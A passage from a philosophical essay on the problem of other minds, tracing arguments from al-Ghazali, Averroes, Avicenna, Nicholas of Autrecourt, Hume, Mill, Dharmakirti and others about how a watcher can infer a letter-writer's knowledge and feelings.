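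Al-Ghazali is certain that someone knew why the hexagon was a good shape, even if the bee did not. Charles Darwin gave a different explanation in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Bees use honey to make wax, so swarms that wasted less honey did better and passed on their building instincts. If this is correct, the shape of the cell could have arisen without anyone planning it. A believer can still hold that God works through natural selection, but can't infer this from the shape alone.

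### The pen in the writer's hand

Al-Ghazali gives his plainest account of who performs an act when he discusses God as the one who harms and benefits. He says that when a sultan decrees a reward in writing, nobody thinks the benefit comes from the pen. Most people credit the writer and think the pen serves him. Those who know better understand that the writer also serves God, much as the pen seems to serve the writer.

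He explains that God creates the writer and the writer's power, and gives him settled motives. The fingers and the pen then move inevitably, and the man cannot fail to will the movement. So God is the one who really writes, "using the man's pen and his hand". This also affects what the watcher may infer about the woman's will. She could have refrained from writing if she had willed to, but on this account she could not have willed anything else.

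A watcher can still infer something about a writer who is compared to a pen. Al-Ghazali holds that God creates power and motives in the writer, and a pen has neither. We can also learn about an instrument from the marks it makes. A broad stroke is evidence of a broad nib, even though the nib did not compose the letter. If God normally produces letters in French through people who know French, then a letter in French is evidence that the woman knows French, even if God is its true author.

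This makes the inference to her mind easier to defend than in the case of the corpse, where God wrote the book without using anyone's knowledge or motives. How much easier depends on whether her power and motives help to bring about the movement or merely accompany it, which is part of what historians dispute about al-Ghazali's occasionalism.

### Averroes on denying causes

Averroes thinks al-Ghazali created the difficulty by separating things from their actions. In *Tahafut al Tahafut* (*The Incoherence of the Incoherence*), he says it is sophistry to deny the causes we observe in sensible things. He holds that each thing has a nature, which its name and definition describe, and that its particular actions follow from this nature. He accepts that something may prevent an action. A man covered in talc may sit in a hot oven without being burned, but fire still has the power to burn.

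Averroes mainly argues that understanding something means grasping it together with its causes, so whoever denies causes must deny that anyone understands anything and is left with mere opinion. He also thinks the theologians undermine their own argument about God. They treat the order of the world as a sign of its maker's knowledge, but if nothing in the world is really connected with anything else, he sees no wisdom there from which to infer a wise maker. In *Faith and Reason in Islam*, he similarly objects to al-Juwayni that a proof which rejects causality leaves the world to coincidence.

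Averroes then asks whose habit al-Ghazali has in mind. He argues that it cannot be God's, because an agent acquires a habit by repeating an action, and the Quran teaches that God's course does not change. Nor can it belong to inanimate things, because only living things have habits, and what people call the habit of an inanimate thing is really its nature. If it is our habit of making judgements, it is simply the way the intellect works, which the philosophers never denied.

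He also doesn't think it helps to say that God creates the knowledge in us. Knowledge has to agree with how things are, so there must be something settled for it to agree with. He compares al-Ghazali's God to a tyrannical prince who follows no law or custom, so nobody can know what he will do next. Al-Ghazali could reply that God chooses to follow a regular course. But we would then know about the woman's power only if we had reason to think that this course includes giving power to people who move as she does.

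Averroes connects the letter much more directly with the woman. He calls the hand the organ of the intellect, by which people perform rational acts such as writing. Life is a condition of reason, so a corpse can't have an intellect of its own. When the watcher infers that the living woman has an intellect, he is tracing an act back to its natural source.

This gives the watcher the conclusion he wants if he knows the natural source of writing. But he has been aware of an intellect guiding a hand only in his own case. Averroes explains why the inference would be reliable if the watcher had identified the right cause, but not how the watcher can identify it when it is hidden in someone else.

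Averroes also goes too far in saying that nobody who denies causes can know anything. Someone who knew only that cotton always burns when fire touches it would know enough to keep cotton away from fire. Observed regularity works less well for other minds, because the watcher sees only the woman's movements and never her knowledge. He could infer her knowledge from her movements much more easily if he knew that it affects what her hand does. A strict occasionalist, unlike Averroes, cannot say that it does.

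### Nicholas of Autrecourt's letters to Bernard

Nicholas of Autrecourt, a theologian born in France around 1300, set a stricter standard for knowledge than either of them. He wrote to Bernard of Arezzo, who lectured at the Franciscans' school. A short biography, *Nicholas of Autrecourt*, counts nine letters, of which only two are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas of Autrecourt* describes how he had to recant his views at the papal court in Avignon in 1346, and then again at the University of Paris.

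The complete letters appear in English in *Nicholas of Autrecourt on Skepticism about Substance and Causality*. In the first, Nicholas attacks Bernard's claim that a person can have a clear perception of something whether or not it exists. He replies that Bernard could not then be certain whether the Pope exists, or even whether Bernard himself has a head or a beard. Nicholas finds this absurd and says that he is certain of the objects of the five senses and of his own acts. He would therefore grant that the watcher can be certain of the ink on the page and of his own thoughts about it.

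In the second letter, he argues that all certainty apart from faith rests on the principle that contradictories cannot both be true. An inference is "evident" in his sense only if accepting the premise and denying the conclusion would be a contradiction. This happens when the conclusion repeats all or part of what the premise means. For example, if there is a house, there is a wall, because a wall is part of what "house" means. But when two things are distinct, the existence of one never makes it evident that the other exists.

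Bernard offers the counterexample that if somebody brings fire to hemp and nothing interferes, there will be heat. Nicholas answers that if the heat is already part of what the premise means, the inference does not go from one thing to another. If it is not, one can deny that there will be heat without contradiction.

Al-Ghazali had begun his discussion of fire and cotton with almost the same thought, that affirming one thing does not affirm another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects his *Incoherence* with the criticism of Aristotelian science that European nominalists developed in the fourteenth century. But Nicholas's rule also applies to an inference that al-Ghazali wanted to keep. A written line and a person who knew how to write it are different things, so one can say without contradiction that the line exists and nobody knew how to write it, which makes this possible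 by al-Ghazali's own test.

Al-Ghazali might say that the line is an act, and that an ordered act by definition has a knowing agent. But the watcher would then need to know that the line was an act in this sense, and he can't tell that from the ink. So Nicholas's rule casts doubt even on the conclusion that *someone* knew how to write the book, which the example of the dead man's hand did not call into question.

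Nicholas would not let us assume that God wrote it, either. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Nicholas of Autrecourt*, he argues in his fifth letter that God may be the only cause, since we are not certain of any other, but that nobody can prove this.

In the second letter, Nicholas concludes that Aristotle had no evident knowledge of any substance except his own soul. By "substance" he means something that we neither perceive with the five senses nor experience in ourselves. He argues that we do not perceive such things directly, because then even country people would know about them, and his rule prevents anyone from inferring them. His examples are a log and a stone, but he says that we lack certainty about any substance joined to matter other than our own soul. This includes the letter-writer's soul, so the watcher can be certain of the colour of her sleeve but not that she has a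 mind.

The rule alone does not make it unreasonable to believe that she has one. Most of what people reasonably believe about one another would fail Nicholas's test, and al-Ghazali would have to give up only his claim that a written word makes us certain of its author's knowledge. But Nicholas also has an argument against merely probable belief. He says that past experience of two things together is what makes it probable that they will occur together again. He once put his hand near a fire and felt hot, so it seems probable to him that he would feel hot if he did it now. But nobody has ever experienced a substance together with its appearances, so nobody can have even a probable belief that substances exist. Nicholas says he is not committed to this conclusion, but he can't refute the argument and invites others to try.

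For other minds, much depends on how we describe the past experience. The watcher has never been aware of the woman's understanding while she wrote, but he has often been aware of writing something and understanding it himself. If these count as experiences of *a person* writing with understanding, he has what Nicholas's argument requires, and it is to some degree probable that the woman understands her letter. He can infer nothing about her from them if they count only as experiences of *himself* doing so.

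## How imagination misleads about what cannot be perceived

Nicholas doubted the woman's understanding because he could find no sound way to infer it. People may also doubt it because they cannot picture it, which is a worse reason. They can picture her hand, her pen and even her brain, but when they try to picture her knowledge of French, they picture either nothing or a page of French. Al-Ghazali thought this failure showed a limit of the imagination and was not evidence about knowledge. He took much of his explanation from Avicenna, who had distinguished several faculties by which animals and people perceive, picture and judge things.

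### The sheep and the wolf

When a sheep meets a wolf, it sees a grey shape and notices a smell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Psychology and Philosophy of Mind*, Avicenna thought that a faculty called the common sense combines such impressions into a single object. A retentive imagination (*khayal*) then keeps the image when the object has gone. Another kind of imagination joins and separates the stored images, which allows animals to dream and people to picture a wolf with wings.

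None of this explains why the sheep runs away, because the wolf's hostility has no colour or smell. Avicenna therefore adds estimation (*wahm*), which grasps features that belong to sensible things but that the senses do not perceive. He calls such a feature a *ma'na*, which translators usually render as "intention", although it need not be anybody's purpose. Estimation grasps the hostility of the wolf in front of the sheep, whereas the intellect can think about hostility in general. Avicenna also holds that estimation works through the brain and that the intellect has no bodily organ.

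In the *Healing*, his philosophical encyclopedia, Avicenna says that some of estimation's judgements are inborn and others come from experience. A sheep fears the first wolf it meets by instinct. A dog beaten with a stick will fear sticks, because the sight of one reminds it of the pain. Estimation can also mislead people about ordinary things. Someone who notices that honey looks like bile may find it disgusting, even though he knows it is honey.

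The sheep detects something hidden in another animal without reasoning, but it may not be detecting a mind. A sheep that ran from anything shaped like a wolf, even a stuffed one, would survive just as well without any idea that the wolf wanted something. The example shows that an animal can respond reliably to a hidden feature in normal conditions, but not that it understands another animal's goal.

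In the eighteenth discussion of the *Incoherence*, al-Ghazali used Avicenna's example of the sheep against him. The philosophers had argued that the intellect cannot be in the body, because whatever is in a body can be divided along with it, and some of the things we know have no parts. Al-Ghazali answered that the hostility a sheep perceives in a wolf has no parts either, since nobody could perceive half of it, yet the philosophers themselves placed estimation, the faculty that perceives it, in the brain. If he is right, a purely bodily creature could still grasp things that have no shape.

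Deborah Black's *Estimation (Wahm) in Avicenna* (1993) is the main modern study of the faculty. Black names al-Ghazali and Averroes as the best-known critics of Avicenna's view. Averroes thought imagination and memory could explain the sheep's behaviour without a further faculty. This dispute matters little for judgements about other minds, because both sides accept that animals and people make quick judgements that go beyond what they see. Black examines estimation in both psychology and logic, and Avicenna finds it most dangerous in logic.

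### Avicenna against the belief that only the sensible exists

Everything we have seen or touched was in some place, so we expect the next thing to be in a place too. *"Intentions" in Avicenna's Psychology and Its Role in Forming the Methodic Experience* connects this kind of generalisation with estimation. The generalisation leads to induction and contributes to empirical knowledge when people apply it to things the senses can perceive, but when they apply it to things the senses cannot perceive, it leads them to judge that whatever exists must have a place.

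Avicenna attacks this judgement in the *Pointers and Reminders*, a late work, where he turns to metaphysics. He says that most people assume that only the sensible exists, and that anything without a place, either of its own or through the body it belongs to, is nothing. He tries to refute them with an example they already accept. We call both Zayd and Amr human, in the same sense of the word, so there is something they share. Anything we can see or picture has a particular size, position and colour. But Amr is less than two metres tall, so if what he shares with Zayd were two metres tall, it could not belong to him. Therefore it has no particular size, and nobody can see or picture it, although we discovered it by thinking about two visible men.

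Avicenna considers the reply that a human being is something with hands and eyes, which we can see. He answers that the same argument applies to the hand, because Zayd's hand has a particular size but what makes it a hand has no particular size.

Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328), a theologian from Damascus who wrote at length against both the philosophers and kalam, gave a better reply. He held that the shared human exists only in people's minds, and that outside them there are only particular men such as Zayd and Amr. This seems enough to stop Avicenna from proving that something non-sensible exists outside minds. But Ibn Taymiyya still concedes a useful point about minds, which is that the thought "human" is not a picture, because a picture would have to show a man of some particular build.

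Avicenna's second argument bears more directly on other people. If only things that fall under sense and estimation existed, he says, then sense and estimation would have to be among those things. But nobody sees sight, and nobody sees love, shame, fear, anger, courage or cowardice, although these belong to beings we do see.

Someone who thinks only sensible things are real could answer that he feels his own fear, and that feeling is a kind of sense. He would then keep the word "sensible" but give up most of his original claim, which was about what people can see, touch and locate. And if the woman with the letter is afraid, the watcher doesn't feel her fear, so he would still have to allow that something can be real without being sensible to the watcher.

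### The three judges

Al-Ghazali wrote *The Standard of Knowledge* (English translation 2024), a handbook of logic, in 1095 to accompany the *Incoherence*. In it he describes sense, estimation and intellect as three judges within each person. People live with the first two from birth and get used to obeying them, so the intellect seems like a stranger when it arrives.

Al-Ghazali begins with errors that everyone will admit. The sun looks small, although astronomers have proved that it is many times larger than the earth. A shadow seems to stand still but is always moving, and a child grows while we watch, although we never see it happen.

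Estimation makes similar errors, some of them about ordinary objects. Al-Ghazali gives the example of a single body with colour, taste, smell and motion. An apple rolling across a table is one such body. Its colour and taste are different things in the same place, but people find this hard to accept. They tend to imagine the qualities side by side, or layered like thin curtains. Al-Ghazali explains that estimation learns from the senses, which tell things apart by place or time, so it cannot easily grasp two things that differ in neither.

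Al-Ghazali corrects these errors by starting with premises that nobody disputes. We first draw a conclusion from them about a familiar subject, where estimation does not lead us to object. Then we apply the same kind of premises, in the same order, to a subject that nobody can picture. If we accepted the premises and the form of the argument but find the conclusion incredible, he says that estimation is at fault.

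In *Moderation in Belief*, al-Ghazali argues that God does not occupy a place. Whatever occupies a place is either moving or at rest there, and whatever is moving or at rest had a beginning, but God had no beginning. A reader may agree with each statement and still feel that a being who is nowhere does not exist. Similarly, people may accept the whole argument from a line of writing to the writer's power, knowledge and will, then ask where the knowledge is and lose confidence in the argument when nobody can show them.

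Al-Ghazali asks why people agree about geometry and arithmetic but disagree about everything else they know through the intellect. Part of his answer is that pictures usually help in mathematics. A student who doubts that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles can draw a triangle and look at it, but drawing the letter-writer won't settle whether he has a will.

### Asking for the colour of knowledge

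In the *Standard*, as in the *Revival*, al-Ghazali says we are certain of a writer's power, knowledge and will although we do not see them. He then invites the reader to think about the power and knowledge themselves. The reader finds that his imagination has given them a shape, a colour and a size, though he knows this is a mistake.

Al-Ghazali blames the dominance of sight. Our imagination can rearrange what we have seen, so we can picture a horse with a human head or a black apple. But if we try to picture a fruit unlike any we have seen, we only change the colour or size of a familiar one. He adds that we tend to give a smell a colour and a shape when we think of it, although we can think of a coloured shape without feeling that it lacks a taste. Nothing about smells justifies this, since colour and taste are both objects of the senses and neither has a better claim to be part of everything.

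The English versions of this passage hide a distinction between estimation (*wahm*), which judges, and imagination (*khayal*), which produces pictures. Josef Meri's translation calls both "imagination". Muhammad Zaidi Bin Isma'il translates the same pages in *Sense-Mind Relationship in Ghazali's Epistemology* and supplies more of the Arabic, which distinguishes the two. Estimation errs when it judges that what we cannot picture is not real. Failing to form a picture of knowledge is not itself an error.

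*Moderation in Belief* contains a sharper version of the test. *Al-Ghazālī on Divine Essence* (Davis, 2005) describes the book as a primer that teaches students to debate rivals, in this case someone who thinks that God must be in some direction from us. If this opponent says that whatever cannot enter the imagination does not exist, al-Ghazali replies that imagination itself would not exist either, because nobody can imagine it. The *Touchstone of Reasoning*, another of his books on logic, applies the same test to estimation. Both versions follow Avicenna's remark that the senses cannot themselves be sensed.

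The reply works because the opponent needs his imagination to make the objection. He can hardly deny that he has one, so he must give up the principle that everything real can be pictured.

But the test does not show that knowledge has no location. The smell of an apple has no colour or shape, yet it is in the kitchen and not in the garden. The woman's knowledge of French could similarly be somewhere in her head without looking like anything. In the *Standard*, al-Ghazali says that power is above occupying space as well as above shape and colour, but he would need a separate argument for the claim about space. Most people who think that knowledge is a state of the brain would easily pass his test, since they do not expect knowledge of French to be visible to a surgeon.

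An observer who fails the test can misjudge the letter-writer in two ways. He may decide that she has no knowledge and that there is only a hand moving in a complicated way. Or he may accept that she has knowledge but picture it as something visible, such as a page of French stored inside her. He would then still have to explain how she understands the page.

### What people can picture and what is possible

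The Jewish philosopher Maimonides (d. 1204) found the opposite mistake in kalam. In part I, chapter 73 of the *Guide of the Perplexed*, he lists twelve premises that he thinks the theologians relied on. The tenth is that whatever people can imagine is possible. The theologians could imagine fire moving downwards or a man the size of a mountain, so they concluded that these things could happen, and that fire rises only because God has chosen to make it rise.

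Maimonides objects that most animals also have imagination, and that it does not enable anyone to tell what is possible. He gives two cases of something that can be proved but not imagined. The first comes from the Greek geometer Apollonius, who proved that a curve and a straight line can come closer together forever and never meet. A modern example is the curve whose height above a straight line is 1 divided by the distance along that line. The height is a tenth at a distance of 10 and a thousandth at a distance of 1,000, but never zero. If we try to picture the whole curve, we either stop somewhere or see it merge with the line.

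His second case is two people standing at opposite ends of the earth's diameter, with their feet towards each other. Anyone who tries to picture them feels that one must fall off, although neither does.

Maimonides's criticism applies to a common way of raising the thick problem of other minds, though not directly to al-Ghazali, whose official test for possibility in the *Incoherence* is the absence of contradiction. The doubter asks us to imagine a woman who writes, talks and laughs but has no thoughts or feelings, and concludes from how easily we do this that there could be such a woman. But a picture of her would be the same as a picture of an ordinary woman, because pictures leave out thoughts and feelings. Being able to imagine her easily is therefore very weak evidence that she is possible. The doubter needs some other reason to think that a person's understanding could be absent while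 everything else stayed the same.

Descartes distinguished picturing from understanding in the last of his *Meditations* (1641). When he thinks of a triangle, he understands that it has three sides and also pictures them. He understands equally well that a chiliagon has a thousand sides, but he cannot picture them. Any vague image he forms is no different from the one he would form of a figure with ten thousand sides.

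The difference between the two figures is nevertheless clear to the intellect. The angles of a figure with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, or 179,640 degrees for a thousand sides and 1,799,640 for ten thousand. Even a drawing would be of little use, because the sides of a regular chiliagon with a radius of ten centimetres would depart from a circle by about half a thousandth of a millimetre.

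Pierre Gassendi, a French philosopher whose objections were among those Descartes published with the book, argued that Descartes understood only what the word "chiliagon" means, and had no better grasp of the thousand angles than his confused image gave him. Descartes replied that we can prove many things about the figure very clearly, which we could not do from a confused image. The reply seems right, since nobody could work out the sum of the angles by inspecting such an image.

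The chiliagon is an imperfect comparison for knowledge because it has a shape, and a person could count its sides in a large enough drawing, but no drawing would let anyone see what a word means to the woman who writes it. Descartes's example still shows that people can know a good deal about something they cannot picture properly, even in geometry, where pictures are supposed to help.

### Ibn Taymiyya on natural judgement

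Ibn Taymiyya thought that the philosophers and theologians used the word "estimation" to dismiss beliefs they could not refute. The belief at issue was that if two things exist, either one is in the other or they are apart. It implies that God is either within the world or outside it. Al-Ghazali regarded the belief as a false judgement of estimation. Ibn Taymiyya replied that people hold it by their sound natural disposition (*fitra*), without having learned it from one another, and that reasoning has to start from such beliefs.

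He also used Avicenna's psychology against the accusation. On Avicenna's account, estimation grasps particular features of particular things, such as the hostility of a wolf. But the belief that any two things are either together or apart is universal, and if only the intellect can make universal judgements, this belief must come from the intellect. A follower of Avicenna could answer that estimation produces the inclination, which the person then puts into general terms. This answer is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say which of our other general beliefs began the same way.

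Ibn Taymiyya's most serious objection is that a proof begins from premises we accept without proof, because they seem obvious. If al-Ghazali uses a proof to overturn another belief that seems obvious, we need a reason to trust the premises more than that belief.

In the *Touchstone*, al-Ghazali imagines a reader who asks how to tell false judgements from true ones when our nature affirms them all with equal confidence. He says that some people have fallen into complete scepticism at this point, and he offers two remedies. The general remedy is to apply estimation to itself, as in the test about imagination. The other is to take disputed questions one at a time and derive each answer from premises that estimation also accepts.

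The second remedy shows less than al-Ghazali thinks. When two premises entail a conclusion we cannot believe, we have to give up either a premise or our disbelief, and logic alone does not determine which. In the argument about God and place, we could keep the belief that everything real is somewhere and give up the premise that whatever is moving or at rest had a beginning. Avicenna rejected that premise because he thought the heavens had always been moving. Al-Ghazali could say that Avicenna was wrong, but not that everyone's natural judgement supported the premise.

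The general remedy is better because it does not depend on disputed premises. Anyone can notice that he has knowledge and cannot say what colour it is. But the remedy refutes only the belief that whatever exists can be pictured. Ibn Taymiyya can accept this argument and keep his own principle by pointing out that knowledge is in the person who knows, and that person is in a place.

In the *Standard*, al-Ghazali also describes a test for beliefs that come from our upbringing. He asks the reader to imagine coming into the world as a rational adult, with no teachers and no experience of society. Al-Ghazali says that such a person could doubt that killing is wrong, but not that two is more than one. The test separates conventional beliefs from natural ones, but it can't show whether a natural belief comes from estimation or from intellect, because this adult would presumably also feel certain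 that everything is somewhere.

So al-Ghazali has an independent test for one error but no general method for deciding when a natural judgement is sound. He makes this difficulty look smaller than it is by comparing estimation with the senses. We can check the size of the sun in several ways, all of which show that it is larger than it looks, but we have no comparable way to check the place of God. The letter-writer's knowledge lies between these cases. Nobody can inspect it directly, but the watcher can ask her to translate a sentence, and he will probably be surprised if he has been wrong about her French.

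Ibn Taymiyya's objection can also support belief in other minds. Most people find it obvious that the people around them think and feel, and they did not reach this belief by argument. If a belief's obviousness is some reason to hold it, the sceptic has to do more than give it a dismissive label. Al-Ghazali's warning still applies, because people have also found it obvious that things had minds when they almost certainly did not.

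### Seeing minds where there are none

David Hume writes in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757) that people tend to imagine all beings as like themselves, and to transfer to them the qualities they know best from their own minds. "We find human faces in the moon, armies in the clouds," he says, and unless experience and reflection correct us, we suppose that whatever hurts or pleases us does so out of malice or good will. He notes that poets give feelings to trees and rivers, and complains that even philosophers said nature had a horror of empty space.

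Hume uses this tendency to explain why people first believed in many gods. He argues that early people worried about storms, illness and the harvest, whose causes they did not know, and imagined these causes as beings with passions like their own, whom they could please with gifts. The ordinary course of nature, he thought, was too familiar to interest them, so they did not make the inference al-Ghazali would have them make, from the order of the world to a designer. Hume notes that gamblers and sailors are especially superstitious, and he attributes this to the large part chance plays in their lives.

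Hume's sailor makes the opposite error to the one al-Ghazali describes. He attributes a mind to the wind without good evidence, whereas people who rely on pictures overlook a mind because it has no visible form. A sheep that can detect hostility in a wolf may make the sailor's error too, by attributing hostility to a log.

Mistakes of this kind may even be worth making. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that seeing people and animals where there are none is a sensible bet under uncertainty. Suppose that running away takes the sheep 1 unit of effort and that failing to run from a real wolf does harm equal to 1,000 units. The sheep should then run whenever the chance of a wolf is greater than one in a thousand. If the chance is two in a thousand, it should run even though there will be no wolf 998 times out of a thousand. This policy helps the sheep stay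 alive, but an observer cannot learn much from its fear about whether there is a wolf.

The error Hume described affects judgements about people as well as storms. If a woman accidentally spills ink on a man's letter, he may be sure she did it on purpose, especially if the letter mattered to him. She does have a mind, so he is wrong only about her will. He took the accident as evidence of a goal because it hurt him. People can make the same mistake when they attribute motives to AI systems.

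Hume's explanation means that feeling certain of a belief about a mind is weak evidence for it, because we would probably feel certain whether or not it was true. The explanation does not by itself show that any particular belief of this kind is false, since the tendency that makes us see armies in the clouds would also make us see a real army.

Al-Ghazali's rule that we should not reject a mind merely because we cannot picture it offers no protection here, because a sailor who believes that the storm is angry could appeal to it too. He might argue that the storm's anger is no more invisible than the letter-writer's knowledge. He is right that being invisible does not count against the anger, but he still has to show that the storm does something that wind and water would not do without anger, such as changing course in response to his pleas.

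## Arguments from analogy and from the best explanation

The watcher faces the same demand as the sailor. If he believes the letter-writer has a mind, he should be able to name something she does that her body would not do without one. John Stuart Mill thought a person could answer this from his own case, since he knows what his own body does when he has thoughts and feelings.

### Mill's argument

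Mill gave the argument in 1865, in a book on the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton. He suggested that a mind might be just a series of actual and possible feelings, counting thoughts and sensations as feelings. Reid had claimed that anyone who believed this would have no evidence of other people's existence. Mill replied that there could be other series of feelings as real as his own, and tried to show how we know about them.

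Suppose the watcher once spilled hot sealing wax on his hand, and now sees the same thing happen to the woman. Mill's argument applies to her as follows.

1. When the wax touched my skin, I felt pain, and then I cried out.
2. In my own case, a burn makes me cry out only by causing pain.
3. The wax has touched her skin and she has cried out, and cries follow burns as regularly in her as they do in me.
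4. So something in her connects the burn with the cry. Either it is a feeling like mine, or it is something else and she is an automaton.
5. A feeling like mine would account for what I see, so I need not suppose anything else.
6. Therefore she felt pain.

Mill defends the fifth step by comparing it with Newton's work on gravity. Newton only had to show that the force that makes an apple fall would keep the planets in their orbits, not that no other force could.

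The comparison makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Newton could calculate how fast the moon should fall towards the earth if gravity acted on it, and check the result against the moon's actual motion. The watcher cannot make such a calculation for the woman's cry, but he can make rougher predictions, such as that she will hold the wax further from her fingers next time. Mill does say that the other facts he observes agree with his conclusion.

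The second step is too strong as Mill states it. Someone who touches a hot stove usually starts to pull his hand away before he feels any pain, because the spinal cord can begin the movement. So even in his own case, the watcher finds some behaviour that feelings did not cause. He would do better to rely on what the woman does next, such as asking for cold water.

Mill appeals to two kinds of evidence that other people have feelings. They have bodies like his, and he knows that his own body has to be in certain states before he can feel anything. They also behave as he does when his feelings cause his behaviour. Most later critics attacked the evidence from behaviour.

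### Earlier versions

Dharmakirti's treatise on other minds survives only in Tibetan translation. Katsura, in *Dharmakīrti's Santānāntarasiddhi*, describes it as one of the first on the subject. According to *Ratnakīrti and the Extent of Inner Space* (2019), Dharmakirti was the first philosopher in any tradition to explicitly recognise solipsism as a threat.

*How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist* (Henkel, 2012) sets out Dharmakirti's inference to other minds. An observer experiences speech and other purposeful actions, which come from consciousness. He is not aware of intending these actions, as he would be if they came from his own consciousness, so they come from another. Dharmakirti's opponents objected that someone who denied the external world had no right to this inference. He answered that they made the same inference, since they too had to begin with their experience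 of a person speaking, and unheard words could not be evidence for anyone.

They also objected that people in dreams speak and act, although nobody else is there. Dharmakirti replied that the inference is valid within the dream because it leads to successful action there, such as a conversation. This reply seems weak, because if a conversation can succeed in a dream without a second person, then a successful conversation while we are awake does not show that there is a second person.

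Scholars disagree about whether Dharmakirti's argument is an argument from analogy. Avramides's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonardon Ganeri's view that it is one "of a sort". Henkel calls it an argument by remainder, because it starts from a claim about all purposeful actions and then rules out the observer's own mind as the source of some of them. Henkel is right about its form, but Dharmakirti still has to explain how he knows that all purposeful actions come from consciousness, since he can trace only his own to their source.

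In the 1670s the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche held that we know our own minds by consciousness but other people's only by conjecture. He thought God had made nature uniform, so that the same bodily conditions produce the same sensations in everyone. But people's eyes, ears and tongues differ considerably, so he concluded that we cannot know what another person's sensations are like. Antoine Arnauld replied in 1683 that we can reason from our ideas of other people's bodies to their minds. This may be an early argument from analogy, but it does not fully answer Malebranche, who never doubted that other people had minds. The watcher could follow Arnauld's reasoning and still not know whether red wax looks the same to the woman as it does to him.

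George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and bishop, held that there is no matter and that the things we see are collections of ideas. In paragraphs 145 to 148 of his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he says that we know other spirits only by their effects, which are the ideas they produce in us. When we look at a man, we see colours and shapes that lead us to suppose that a mind like ours accompanies them, but we do not see the man himself, if by "man" we mean something that thinks. Berkeley had argued earlier in the book that ideas which do not depend on our own will must come from another will. The watcher's idea of ink is one of these, because he cannot choose whether to see it when he opens his eyes.

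But the other will might be God's. Berkeley himself says that the woman's will can only move her limbs, and that God decides whether anyone else perceives the movement. Henkel takes up Jonathan Bennett's objection that God would then be enough to explain everything the watcher sees, so the watcher would have no reason to believe in the woman. Al-Ghazali had the same difficulty with the writing corpse. On Henkel's reading, Berkeley answers that the regularity of our experience shows that God is good and so would not deceive us about other people. Henkel objects that a torturer would also want his victim to have regular experience, since he has to keep the victim alive and lucid, and might well invent loved ones for the victim to worry about.

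### A conclusion that nobody can check

Ratnakirti, an eleventh-century philosopher of Dharmakirti's own school, thought the inference failed because nobody could confirm it. A traveller who sees smoke on a hill can infer a fire because he would see the fire if he walked up the hill. But the watcher cannot perceive the woman's intention, however close he gets. Indian writers also spoke of a digestive fire in the stomach, which nobody sees. Ratnakirti argued that an intention nobody else can perceive differs from the intentions we know to cause actions as much as this digestive fire differs from the kind that makes smoke.

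Ratnakirti also asked how anyone could tell his own mind from another. He argued that we must be aware of two things to know that they are distinct, and each of us is aware of only one mind. *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds* (Perrett, 2017) therefore treats Dharmakirti as asking how we know about other minds and Ratnakirti as asking how we can even conceive of them. Ratnakirti accepted that other minds exist in the everyday sense, which leaves room for the compassion that Buddhists try to cultivate. He denied only that they exist ultimately. His argument seems to count equally against one's own mind, which would have no boundary either.

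In 1968, Don Locke repeated the objection that we cannot directly check our conclusions about other minds. A common reply is that we also draw conclusions about the past, which we cannot go back and observe. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson thought this reply inadequate because of the difference Ayer saw between the past and other minds, but they questioned whether that difference matters. If the conclusion could be verified directly, it could also be refuted directly, so a watcher who cannot check it loses a possible disproof as well as a possible proof.

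Hyslop's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Carl Wellman's point that the chance of getting more evidence later does not change the strength of the evidence one already has. This seems right. If the traveller learns that a landslide has closed the path up the hill, the smoke is no worse as evidence of a fire. Ratnakirti could answer that smoke is good evidence only because people have climbed other hills and found fires there. It is fair to demand past experience of the connection, but that does not require a way to check this particular case. The watcher has such experience from one person.

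### One case

Generalising from a single case is usually a mistake. A visitor who found a piano in the only house they had entered in a town would be foolish to conclude that every house there has one. Norman Malcolm thought the argument from analogy was no better. He also denied that people learn what pain is from their own case.

Ayer replied that the watcher has noticed many connections between his feelings and his behaviour, in all sorts of circumstances, and that each counts as a case. Hyslop, who defends the argument from analogy, rejects this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Not all of the watcher's own behaviour goes with a mental state, so his observations support only the conclusion that much human behaviour does. That could be true even if some people who behaved just as he does had no mental states. Similarly, if the visitor looks at the same piano every day for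 forty years, he makes about 14,600 observations of only one house.

Hyslop and Jackson argue that one case can be enough if it reveals a cause. The visitor learns nothing about why the house has a piano, so he has no reason to expect one next door. But a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gallium can reasonably expect the next to melt at the same temperature, because a sample's composition determines its melting point. Hyslop and Jackson think that the watcher's own case can similarly reveal a causal link between mental states and other events.

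The chemist can rely on other chemists, who have melted many samples of many substances and found that samples of the same composition behave alike. The watcher has no such evidence, because nobody has compared minds in this way. Human bodies do digest food and fight infection in similar ways, which makes it somewhat less likely that they differ completely in whether they produce feelings. A sceptic can reply that more than one person can observe these processes, but he would then need a reason why the likeness should be limited to what more than one person can observe.

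### Like effects and like causes

Even if the watcher knows that his own pain made him cry out, the woman's cry may have had some other cause. A pavement can be wet because it has rained or because somebody has washed the street. The principle that like effects have like causes is false, and Mill's evidence from behaviour appears to rely on it.

Hyslop repairs the argument by reversing its direction. The principle that like causes have like effects is much safer, and Hyslop regards it as the principle that nature is uniform. The watcher's experience of himself leads him to suppose that states of his body, particularly his brain, cause his mental states. The woman has a brain like his, so when it is in a similar state, it should cause a similar mental state. Her cry still suggests that her brain is in that state, but the argument no longer goes directly from the cry to the pain.

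In effect, Hyslop relies on Mill's evidence from the body and gives up the direct inference from behaviour. I can use his argument without knowing how my brain produces pain, but I do need to know which likenesses matter. Malebranche's point about the differences between people's sense organs applies here too, since no two brains are exactly alike. The likeness is probably close enough for pain, because burns affect nearly everyone's nerves in much the same way. It does not help the watcher decide whether the woman knows French, because a person who knows French and one who does not may have brains that look the same in every way he can discover, so he has to go back to what she does.

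The repair also helps little when the other body is very different from ours. Before using it to decide whether a bee feels anything, the watcher has to decide how closely the bee's nervous system must resemble his own.

### The best explanation

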